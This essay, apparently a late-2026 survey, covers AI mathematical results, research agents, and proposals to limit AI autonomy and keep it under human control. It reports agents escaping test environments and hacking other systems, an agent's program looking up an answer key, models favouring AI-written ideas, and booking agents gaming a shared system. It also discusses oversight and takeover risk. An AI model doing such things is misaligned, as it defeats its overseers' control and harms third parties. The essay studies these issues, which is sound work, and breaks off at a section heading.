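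*Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety* (Pi, 2025) extends the objection to AI safety research, arguing that researchers work on making AGI safe as if its arrival were certain, and so skip the question of whether the public wants it. Many take money from the companies building it, which affects what they can comfortably ask. Governments, for their part, have discussed the subject at invitation-only meetings of experts. Pi prefers the approach of France's AI Action Summit, whose organizers gathered more than 10,000 contributions from citizens, although most of the views were European or American. The charge about inevitability is too sweeping, since the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whom Pi cites among those warning about AGI, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. The charge about money is harder to dismiss, because funding can influence researchers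 even when they act in good faith.

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman". She recalls asking Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She fears that people who talk this way come to value human agency less. Part of the essay relies on the claim that AI systems have no inner experience, which nobody knows how to test, but her objection to the word does not depend on that claim. Even if a conscious machine beat people on every test, it would still be an open question whether the tests covered what matters.

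### The mathematics of 2026

Those who see AI as a solver can point to results on matrix multiplication from 2026. Multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices, or tables of numbers, by the schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ steps, so doubling $n$ means eight times the work. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about seven times the work, and over the following decades researchers lowered the exponent of $n$ to about 2.37. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4 is achievable, which means about 4.8 times the work for each doubling. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) lists several mathematicians who then proved this in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) adds an explicit algorithm. On November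 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. It shows that a faster method would make it possible to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly until it was smaller than a separate theorem allows. Together the proofs settle a question that had been open for more than fifty years, though they will not speed up anyone's computer, because they describe how the work grows for enormous matrices.

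By July, Claude Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that resolves the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a finite-dimensional space, every complex linear transformation maps some line into itself, and mathematicians use such lines to break a complicated transformation into simpler parts. The problem asks whether something similar always holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles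 still make sense, for transformations that stretch no vector by more than a fixed factor. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal version of the proof and ran it through three independent checking programs. Its report, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), confirms that the proof addresses the Hilbert-space problem and not the version for more general Banach spaces, where counterexamples already existed.

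These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. They are less relevant to solutionism, because in each case mathematicians had written down the question decades earlier and agreed on what would count as an answer. When AI systems produce new statements in bulk, stating the problem becomes a source of error even in mathematics. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files in OpenAI's October collection did not state the theorem the accompanying paper claimed. A checking program can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one.

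The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years, raises a further difficulty. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Six checking programs accept it, but according to Novaknown, no human has read it. If mathematicians had wanted only to know whether the hypothesis was true, they could have stopped there. But *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) reports that three mathematicians have proposed a public project to extract a proof that people can read and to study the new mathematics inside it. They also want to understand why the hypothesis is true, a question that its formal statement does not cover.

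### Work without an answer key

Most research cannot be checked automatically the way a formal proof can. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and people graded the results against the standard the group expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This is the mismatch between scores and real use that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe. Two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would, but in the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better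 work by people. The last failing matters a good deal for autonomy, because a system that cannot recognize when its work falls short is unlikely to improve it.

A larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gave 26 language models the puzzles behind recent preprints, withheld the authors' hypotheses, and asked the models to propose their own. Each preprint's authors then rated five of the proposals for novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, for a total of 25,139 sets of ratings.

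The models hardly ever proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Scientists did so in only 0.8 per cent of papers, but in nine out of ten of those cases, no model did. In mathematics, by contrast, two of AI's most famous results were counterexamples. The comparison is loose because the models were different, but a likely reason for the contrast is that a proof checker can verify a refutation as easily as a proof, while published science, from which the models learn, mostly reports effects that exist.

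AI ideas got their lowest ratings in the social sciences. Bao and colleagues suggest that scholars in these fields disagree about their own categories, which leaves a model with no settled view to reproduce. Critics of solutionism would have predicted the low ratings, but the ratings only weakly support their case. The differences between fields were small, and Bao and colleagues offer their explanation only as an interpretation. The scientists also knew that the ideas came from AI, and the models had one attempt each, whereas a research agent can test and revise its ideas.

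The same study, by Bao and colleagues, casts doubt on some bolder claims for autonomous research. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) describes a system that takes a problem from a human expert, forms hypotheses, runs experiments and writes papers that automated AI reviewers rate higher, on average, than human papers from leading machine-learning conferences. When Bao and colleagues had AI models judge hypotheses, the models' scores correlated only weakly with experts' scores, never above 0.35, and favored AI-generated ideas. One model gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 out of 9 for novelty, compared with 6.20 for the scientists' own. ScientistTwo's better evidence is that its methods outperform the best human-designed ones on measured tasks, where the score does not depend on a reviewer's judgment.

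The broadest test of agents working without close direction ran for twelve weeks in 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories gave 936 agents hardware, budgets and topics, then left them to write studies, review one another and start a journal. The agents were good at checking work. In 15 minutes, the journal's AI editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious flaw in each, including a program that looked up the answer key. The agents were worse at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 per cent treated this as proof that no effect existed, and some agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

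New ideas were even rarer. Organizers compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, with 166 human papers. Ninety per cent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, against 20 per cent of the agents' studies. This comparison gives people an advantage, because major conferences had accepted all of their papers. In a second comparison, with 202 human preprints that had not been selected this way, people still led in novelty, but by only 0.39 points on a ten-point scale. However, two AI models did the rating, and if they shared the bias that Bao and colleagues found, the real gap is wider.

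Other developers of research agents report the same weakness. Ha (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, says that fully autonomous agents have a "limited ideation radius" and offers a system that people can use as a partner or leave to run alone. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) let agents choose their own questions and carry them through to finished papers. AI reviewers tend to be lenient, but they still rated these papers low on novelty. The study concludes that autonomous agents now most need to improve at forming questions that matter.

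### The disputed CRISPR-like discovery

Observers often can't tell what a system did by itself, though all of this assumes they can. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists use to edit genes. Its function was still unknown in early October. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that the search had more human guidance than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery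 on its own?* (September 2026) reports Anthropic's answer that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

That answer addresses copying but not guidance, which Mestre thought more likely. Guidance is hard to detect from outside because a small amount can have a large effect. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the one or two sentences that set the research area changed what kind of research the agents did. A biologist who tells agents in one line which family of genes to look near has done part of the discovery, and the 21 hours of searching would look much the same either way. A full log of the prompts, and of each time a person chose one lead over another, would show how much people contributed. Outsiders could also give an earlier copy of the model only the instructions that Anthropic describes and see whether it finds the enzymes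 again.

Credit is no clearer in mathematics. The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credits a mathematician at the company "with the help of" Claude. Novaknown credits the Riemann proof to Claude, while Torres credits it to Levent Alpöge. An AI result can also contain earlier human work that goes unnoticed. Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Novaknown reports that 14 of them were already in the literature. Earlier work cannot explain the matrix result, since nobody had published that answer before, but the Erdős cases are a reason to search the literature before crediting a machine with an original idea.

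### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect it to improve rapidly, but think changes in people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. A task is verifiable if someone can easily check whether an answer is right, which is possible for a formal proof or a program with a complete set of tests, but not for a client report or a choice of research question.

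Simple arithmetic shows why the difference is so large. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, and a reliable checker picks out any correct answer, then the chance of success after $k$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a more than 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 500. Without a checker, a person or program has to choose one of the 500 answers, and the extra attempts are only as useful as the chooser's judgment is good. Developers can also use the checker's verdicts to train the next model. Poor judgment makes both the extra attempts and the training much less useful. When Bao and colleagues asked AI models which of two hypotheses experts had found more novel, the models were right 53 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

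Human judgment does not scale easily either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that within weeks produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. It estimates that a full review would take months. As producing research takes less effort, more of the remaining work is deciding what is correct and worth having. Even AI research, where a training run yields a score, is only partly verifiable, because there is no such score for the choice of which run to try.

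Early signs indicate that judgment is partly learnable. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on their scientists' ratings, and in 69 per cent of biology comparisons it picked the hypothesis that an expert found more novel. Human reviewers at scientific conferences agree on which of two papers is better only about 61 per cent of the time. The tasks differ, so these figures do not show that the model is a better judge than a scientist. The model also learned the tastes of 2026, which scientists will revise. The result still suggests that the chasm comes partly from a lack of good training data, which developers can collect.

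One good sign that the gap is closing would be models meeting Epoch's standard for its employees on new tasks, with graders who don't know whether a person or a machine did the work. Another would be scientists choosing AI's hypotheses as often as their colleagues', without knowing the source, and later finding that the AI's held up. For the agent society, a good sign would be human researchers starting to use methods and concepts that agents introduced. Better scores on benchmarks with answer keys would not show that the gap is closing. If several more generations of models kept improving at proofs and programs without any of these signs appearing, Kapoor and colleagues would be right that the two kinds of task are moving apart.

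The housing dispute would need a different test because the residents of a city want different things, whereas Epoch knows what it wants from its open-ended tasks. A model could write a housing report that satisfied the most demanding expert and still leave the residents as divided as before. As a test, a council could give both sides the same trusted forecasts. If most opponents of the flats then accepted them, the dispute was largely about facts, and a better problem solver would have helped to settle it. If both sides believed the forecasts and still disagreed, they would have to settle it by bargaining or a vote.

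## The proposal not to build fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that people run more risk the more control they give an AI agent, so developers should never give one full control. Their objection applies even when everyone agrees on the problem, whereas critics of solutionism object to giving machines certain kinds of problem. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed laws with a similar aim, and Microsoft has drafted rules for its own models.

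### Five levels of control

Mitchell and her co-authors rank agents by how much of a program's flow the AI model controls. The last column of this table illustrates their levels with an imaginary online shop that uses AI to handle complaints.

| Level | What the model determines | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarizes a complaint for a clerk |
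| Router | Which path the program takes | Sends the complaint to refunds or to deliveries |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | Fills in the amount and account for a refund |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, in what order, and when to stop | Looks up the order, pays the refund, writes to the customer and closes the case |
| Fully autonomous agent | What the functions are, because it writes and runs new code | Finds no tool for partial refunds and writes one |

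In a semi-autonomous system, people keep some of the control. Even a multi-step agent can use only the functions that developers have given it. If a shop's refund function has a $100 limit, the agent cannot pay out $500 in a single refund. It could still pay $100 five times, which illustrates a risk the paper describes, that steps that look safe individually can cause harm together.

The paper defines the top level in two ways. Its list of levels includes any model that creates and runs new code, while its introduction reserves full autonomy for systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents now routinely write and run new code. The AI that moved the Bun project to another programming language was fully autonomous by the first definition, but whether it was by the second depends on what limits its engineers had set.

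*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scale, taken from a 1990 work on control systems. A first-level system achieves the objectives people set, a second-level system also adapts to changes around it, and a third-level system develops its own objectives. In the paper, a third-level system counts as fully autonomous if it has no responsible human oversight. The Bun agent would not qualify, because somebody else chose its objective. If made into law, the two papers' proposals would ban quite different systems.

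### Fourteen values

Mitchell and her co-authors base their case against fully autonomous agents on a review of fourteen values, including accuracy and truthfulness. They collected statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys, case studies and the news, and sorted the claimed benefits and harms by value. Then they considered how raising a system's level of autonomy would affect each value.

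Some risks come from the underlying language model and exist at every level, but autonomy makes them worse. If a model invents a fact in a summary, it misleads one clerk, who can check it, but a multi-step agent may base its next five actions on the invented fact. Privacy and security suffer because an agent needs access to personal information and accounts to be useful. An agent that arranges meetings needs a calendar and contact list, and one that shops needs access to a bank account, which it could empty. At the four lower levels, developers control the code and can, for example, block contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may get around such limits in a way nobody foresaw.

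For other values, the benefits grow along with the risks. A more autonomous agent needs less guidance, so it can help its user with more things, but it also comes closer to replacing an employee. It may save hours of work, or make a long chain of mistakes that takes hours to fix. The paper lists possible gains from autonomy in assistance, efficiency, equity and relevance, and its appendix lists "maximum possible automation" as a benefit of the top level. The paper nevertheless concludes that there is "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents", which does not match its own list.

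The paper reasons about risk but does not measure it, either by counting incidents or by comparing systems. Part of its argument is nearly true by definition, since a person who gives up control has fewer chances to stop a mistake. Elsewhere it assumes what it needs to show. For example, the appendix describes fully autonomous systems as acting on fictions "without possibility of verification or correction", but engineers can read an agent's code and logs afterward and can often undo what it did.

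### When a human check helps

The paper's main historical example is a false alarm from 1980, when American computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People then compared the warning systems and discovered the error. They had time to check and information that did not come from the faulty system.

The opposite happened over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The collision-avoidance system on a Russian airliner signaled the crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The airliner hit a cargo plane, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

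A short calculation helps to explain the difference. Suppose a machine takes a wrong action with probability $p$. A human reviewer stops a share $c$ of the wrong actions but also, by mistake, a share $w$ of the right ones. The chance of a bad outcome is then

$$p(1-c) + (1-p)w$$

A human reviewer might stop 80 per cent of a machine's wrong actions and 2 per cent of its right ones. If the machine errs 10 per cent of the time, and blocking a right action also counts as a bad outcome, the reviewer cuts bad outcomes from 10 per cent to 3.8 per cent. If engineers reduce the machine's error rate to 1 per cent, the same reviewer raises bad outcomes from 1 per cent to about 2.2 per cent. Human review therefore does not always lower risk, and a reviewer who is useful today can do harm as the machine improves.

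The calculation treats all bad outcomes as equally harmful, which they seldom are. Wrongly blocking a refund does less harm than wrongly deleting a database. If a missed error does 100 times as much damage as a mistaken veto, the same reviewer reduces total damage by almost four fifths, even with the better machine. This supports human checks on actions that could do serious harm and are hard to reverse, provided that a delay does little harm. The Überlingen collision was an exception, because overriding the machine was as dangerous as any mistake it could have made.

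### Keep the Future Human

Aguirre (2025) is a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, he objects to high autonomy only when it is combined with broad generality and high intelligence. He expects that a system with all three could replace people wholesale, and thinks nobody could control one that far surpassed humans. He wants developers to build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. Self-driving cars would qualify because they are narrow, and so would a passive system that only answered questions, however intelligent and general it was. A personal assistant could be both general and autonomous as long as it was weak. Mitchell's levels do not account for how capable a model is, so such an assistant would not be exempt under them.

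He compares tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but easier to manage than a pet tiger. Asked whether people could manage powerful tools, he answers "a clear...maybe".

Aguirre's proposed limits start with computing power, because developers need enormous amounts of it and very few firms can make the chips. Developers would have to report any model that used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations in total or ran at more than $10^{18}$ a second. Governments would prohibit any output that took more than $10^{27}$ operations, counting training, and would cap the speed at which a system could run at $10^{20}$ operations a second, roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. When Aguirre wrote, no developer had used $10^{27}$ operations to train a system. Chips could help enforce the rules, for example by shutting down unless they regularly received a new license, much as a phone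 maker can lock a stolen phone.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so Aguirre adds strict liability for systems that combine all three properties. Their developers would pay for any harm even if they had been careful, as the law already requires of people who transport explosives, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim a "safe harbor" and would normally be liable only when at fault. Suppose a supervisor who costs $5 a task prevents an average of $8 of harm to outsiders. A company that isn't liable for that harm saves $5 a task by dropping the supervisor, but under strict liability it would lose $3 on average. Licenses would come later, with requirements ranging from simple notification to numerical guarantees of safety before development begins.

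Aguirre admits that the caps would become less effective over time. He cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for the most capable systems, in five years $10^{25}$ operations would achieve what $10^{27}$ does now, and the cap would have to drop to the level at which developers now only file a report.

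A footnote contains the more serious admission that it may be hard to build a very capable general system "that can't be easily turned autonomous". Mitchell's sample code shows why. A two-line loop turns a model into a multi-step agent by running another step whenever the model's output calls for one, and anyone with free access to a passive model could add such a loop. Aguirre suggests training models that plan poorly or that avoid questions about what to do, and Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a predictor without goals is a more developed attempt at the same thing. Until such an approach works, a safe harbor for passive systems has to depend on who can use the model and what software they can put around it.

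He also thinks people would "lose surprisingly little" by forgoing AGI, though he concedes that cures for disease would take longer. He notes that AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, a large language model. Some of the mathematical results of 2026 came from general-purpose models, which fits his argument less well but doesn't refute it, since a mathematician can put a question to a passive system and check the proof.

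### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has taken up part of this idea without giving up on superintelligence. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy, which sounds much like Tool AI.

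On September 14, 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public comment. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the code is 37 pages long and applies to the models that Microsoft develops itself. These models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways that people can understand. The code takes priority over users' wishes and the task at hand. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*, adds that it sets absolute limits in areas such as cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, and forbids models from escaping human control by deceiving people or colluding.

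Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must count any violation of the code as a failure. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and could do so only by using a colleague's password to delete files. Developers who score it on free space alone would count this as success, but under the code it is a failure, and the agent should leave the job undone.

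Microsoft's draft code of conduct restricts how a model behaves, whereas Mitchell and Aguirre want to restrict what developers build. A model at the top of Mitchell's scale could write and run its own code and still comply with the draft, and Microsoft AI already offers a coding model that it describes as agentic. The draft also works only if training makes the model follow it, while a cap on computing power would limit even a model that didn't. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody can yet tell how well it works.

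### Agents that left their test environments

Microsoft's draft appeared after a series of incidents with AI agents. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Formal investigations could follow as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report of December 4 that Reuters summarized. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption applies to tests of this kind, which would leave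 agents outside the law at the stage when developers know least about them.

A test environment is the kind of predefined constraint that Mitchell's definition mentions. Her levels describe how much control developers mean to keep, and these agents took more control than developers meant to give them. The incidents support her concern about guardrails. They are weaker evidence that risk rises with autonomy, because showing this would require knowing how many similar agents stayed inside their test environments and how often less autonomous systems do harm.

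### Approvals, speed and rivals

Many engineers would reply that human approval soon becomes a formality. If an employee approves 200 actions a day and one in a thousand is harmful, a harmful one turns up about once a week, after the employee has approved nearly a thousand good ones. Mitchell's paper itself warns that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is usually right. Reviewers may also lose the skill to judge work they no longer do.

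The critics can answer that people can keep control without approving every step. A refund function capped at $100 works even when no one is paying attention. Mitchell and her co-authors ask for reliable override systems and clear boundaries as well as oversight. Aguirre wants every autonomous part of a system to come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He hopes that software will eventually prove, for instance, that a person can always shut a program down, though such proofs are feasible today only for short programs and simple properties. This answers the problem of inattention well, but it makes safety depend on the boundary instead of the reviewer, and the 2026 incidents show that boundaries fail too.

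Others reply that some tasks are safer without people. Mitchell's paper gives the example of bomb-disposal robots, and collision avoidance is another. Adewumi and colleagues cite a 2022 moral argument for fully autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war, but object that it does not specify whose laws apply or how anyone would check compliance. Most of these examples are compatible with the proposals. A bomb-disposal robot need not write its own code, and Aguirre's strictest rules exempt narrow systems. Software security is a harder case. AI has already drafted repairs for hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel, and if attackers use fast, general agents, defenders who wait for a person to approve each repair may be too late.

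The other common objection is competition, and Barnett and colleagues raise a version of it about automation. Aguirre answers that nobody would win the race, because an uncontrollable AGI would take power away from whoever built it. A government that understood this would hold back out of self-interest, just as armies have not pursued cloned soldiers. He concedes that others have rarely stopped a great power from developing a technology it badly wanted. His answer therefore depends on leaders sharing his belief that they could not control the system. It also does little for an ordinary firm that risks losing customers to a cheaper rival if it keeps its supervisors. Liability is a better answer for such a firm, at least where the rival faces the same law.

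Companies' attitudes have shifted somewhat. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, promised to stop work on any system that might escape human control, and called this a novel position in the industry. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that nine months later Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were all calling for slower development. According to *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), Suleyman now wants laboratories to coordinate and to disclose to third parties how capable their models are. Calling for restraint requires little of a company, however. A company that held back a profitable agent because it could not control it would provide much better evidence that competitors can wait.

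### Comparing incidents across levels

Investigators could use incident records to test Mitchell's inference if companies published incident rates as well as individual accounts. For each level of autonomy, they would need the number of tasks, the number of harmful actions, the damage those actions did, and the near misses that a person or a fixed limit stopped. A simple comparison could still mislead, because companies may give their most autonomous agents the hardest jobs, which would make autonomy look more dangerous than it is, or may grant autonomy only to models that have proved reliable, which would make it look safer.

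A fairer test would give the same model the same tasks and randomly assign each run one of three sets of rules: approval for every step, only fixed limits, or freedom for the agent to write its own tools. Serious harm is rare, so the test would have to be large. If one task in 10,000 goes badly wrong under one set of rules and two in 10,000 under another, running 100,000 tasks under each would produce about 10 incidents and 20 incidents, still too few to rule out chance with much confidence. Researchers could run the riskiest versions on simulated systems, though an agent may behave differently if it detects the simulation.

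If harm rose steadily with each level of autonomy, Mitchell's general claim would be right. A sharp jump in harm at the highest level would support a ban on full autonomy in particular, and would suggest that multi-step agents are acceptable. If runs that required human approval went wrong as often as runs that didn't, approval would be a formality, and developers should focus on fixed limits. In fields where reviewers caused more harm than they prevented, regulators should let the machine act alone.

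None of these results would settle Aguirre's claim about superintelligence, because ordinary accidents do not include a system that people permanently failed to stop, and a low accident rate among weaker agents would not prove that a much stronger one was safe.

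## The argument that an AI trained alone will not cooperate

Aguirre and the Hugging Face researchers worry about agents that people cannot control. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes harm from systems that stay under control and do exactly what their users ask. Rakshit Trivedi, an independent researcher, wrote it with Natasha Jaques, Logan Cross, Alexander Sasha Vezhnevets and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. Solipsism is the idea that only one's own mind exists, and the paper uses the word for AI that developers train and test as if nobody would react to it. A "solipsistic superintelligence" would be extremely good at any task that stays the same while it works. Trivedi and his co-authors think it would be bad at living alongside people, institutions and other AI systems, which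 change their behavior once it arrives.

### Three assumptions

The paper identifies three assumptions in the usual way of building AI. Exogeneity is the assumption that the system's actions don't change how the world produces data. Stationarity is the assumption that the data a system receives in use will resemble its training data. Singleton framing treats the system as the only actor, and people and other programs as things to predict, like the weather.

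Developers make all three assumptions when they build a language model. They train it on a fixed collection of text, adjust it with a frozen reward model (a program that imitates people's ratings), and score it on a fixed list of questions. The questions stay the same as the model improves, whereas a competitor or a regulator might change its behavior in response.

### From one actor to many

The standard mathematical model of an agent acting step by step is the Markov decision process. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

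$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots\right]$$

where:

- $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, such as which restaurant tables are free;
- $a_t$ is the agent's action, such as booking one of them;
- $\pi$ is the policy, the rule that picks an action in each state;
- $R$ is the reward for an action in a state;
- $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

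The function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $P$ and $R$ do not depend on the agent's policy.

A Markov game has several actors, each with its own actions and rewards, and the next state depends on what all of them do. As long as the others keep their habits, one actor can treat those habits as part of $P$, and the game looks like a decision process. That is why training on past data works at all. But if the others change their habits in response to the policy $\pi$, the actor faces new odds, $P_\pi$, that differ from the old $P$. Trivedi and colleagues call this endogenous non-stationarity, because the agent's own policy causes the change, whereas a change of season would happen anyway. The result is a train-test-deploy gap:

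$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$$

Here $J_{\text{train}}$ is the policy's score on past data and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ is its score after everyone else has responded.

### Phantom bookings

The paper opens with a Friday evening in 2027, when three rival reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings. It gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose 900 parties want to eat out and the city has 1,000 tables. Each party's booking agent reserves one table, and 90 per cent of parties get one at a time that suits them. A developer then trains an agent on last year's records, and it learns to hold three tables and release two of them an hour before dinner. Tested on those records, this strategy gets its user a suitable table 99 per cent of the time.

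Rival agents learn the same trick. The first 333 parties to book now hold almost every table. An hour before dinner they release 666 tables, and other parties take half of those, so about 666 of the 900 parties eat out, or 74 per cent. Restaurants with empty tables start overbooking. This would help if they could predict how many tables will be released, but the agents keep changing tactics, so some restaurants turn away parties with confirmed bookings while others still have empty tables. Suppose that lowers the share of parties who eat out to 70 per cent. The agent's gap is then 29 points, its users are worse off than before anybody had it, and restaurants serve 630 parties instead of 810.

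The paper calls a policy self-undermining if changes that raise its training score lower its score in use. In symbols, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable settings:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}} < 0$$

In the example, $\theta$ could be the number of tables an agent tries to hold. Trivedi and colleagues derive conditions under which this happens, mainly that other actors respond in their own interest and that their response hurts the agent enough to outweigh the direct gain. The derivation is fine, but the result follows largely from the conditions, which amount to saying that a trick fails when the reaction hurts the agent more than the trick helps it. How often reactions are that harmful is an empirical question, and some even help a system, as when people learn to ask a chatbot clearer questions.

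### Why serving each user is not enough

This table gives the chance, in per cent, that an agent's user gets a suitable table. The figures are again invented.

| | Other agents hold one table | Other agents hold three |
|---|---|---|
| This agent holds one | 90 | 60 |
| This agent holds three | 99 | 70 |

The user is better off if the agent holds three bookings, whatever the others do. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, although all would do better if all cooperated. An agent perfectly aligned with its user's wishes will therefore make phantom bookings. A developer could align it with everybody's interests so that it refused to make them. But if the others kept making them, its user's chances would fall from 70 to 60 per cent, and the user might well switch to a rival's agent.

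An equilibrium is a situation in which no actor can do better by changing only its own behavior, and a game can have several. If the same agents meet every Friday and can tell who cheated, it can be an equilibrium for everyone to hold one table, and also for everyone to hold three. An agent that breaks the one-table custom gains 9 points on the first Friday, but if the others retaliate it loses 20 on every later one. Cheating doesn't pay if

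$$9 < \frac{20\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, if } \gamma > 0.31$$

The honest custom can last, in other words, if agents value next Friday at least about a third as much as this one.

Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society reaches good equilibria and avoids bad ones. Their "equilibrium selection risk" is the welfare lost when a new system moves society from a better equilibrium to a worse one. If welfare is the number of parties who get dinner, the loss here is 180. The loss may be hard to undo, because an agent hurts its user if it alone goes back to one table. Under this definition, fierce competitors can be cooperating if their competition leads to good results. The paper's title is a little odd under this definition, because it calls a single system uncooperative when the definition describes a society.

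Some people expect markets to weed out uncooperative systems. The paper replies that markets do this when partners meet repeatedly, recognize each other and can punish cheats. But AI agents often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and their developers can retrain them or release them under another name.

### Pricing algorithms and the Flash Crash

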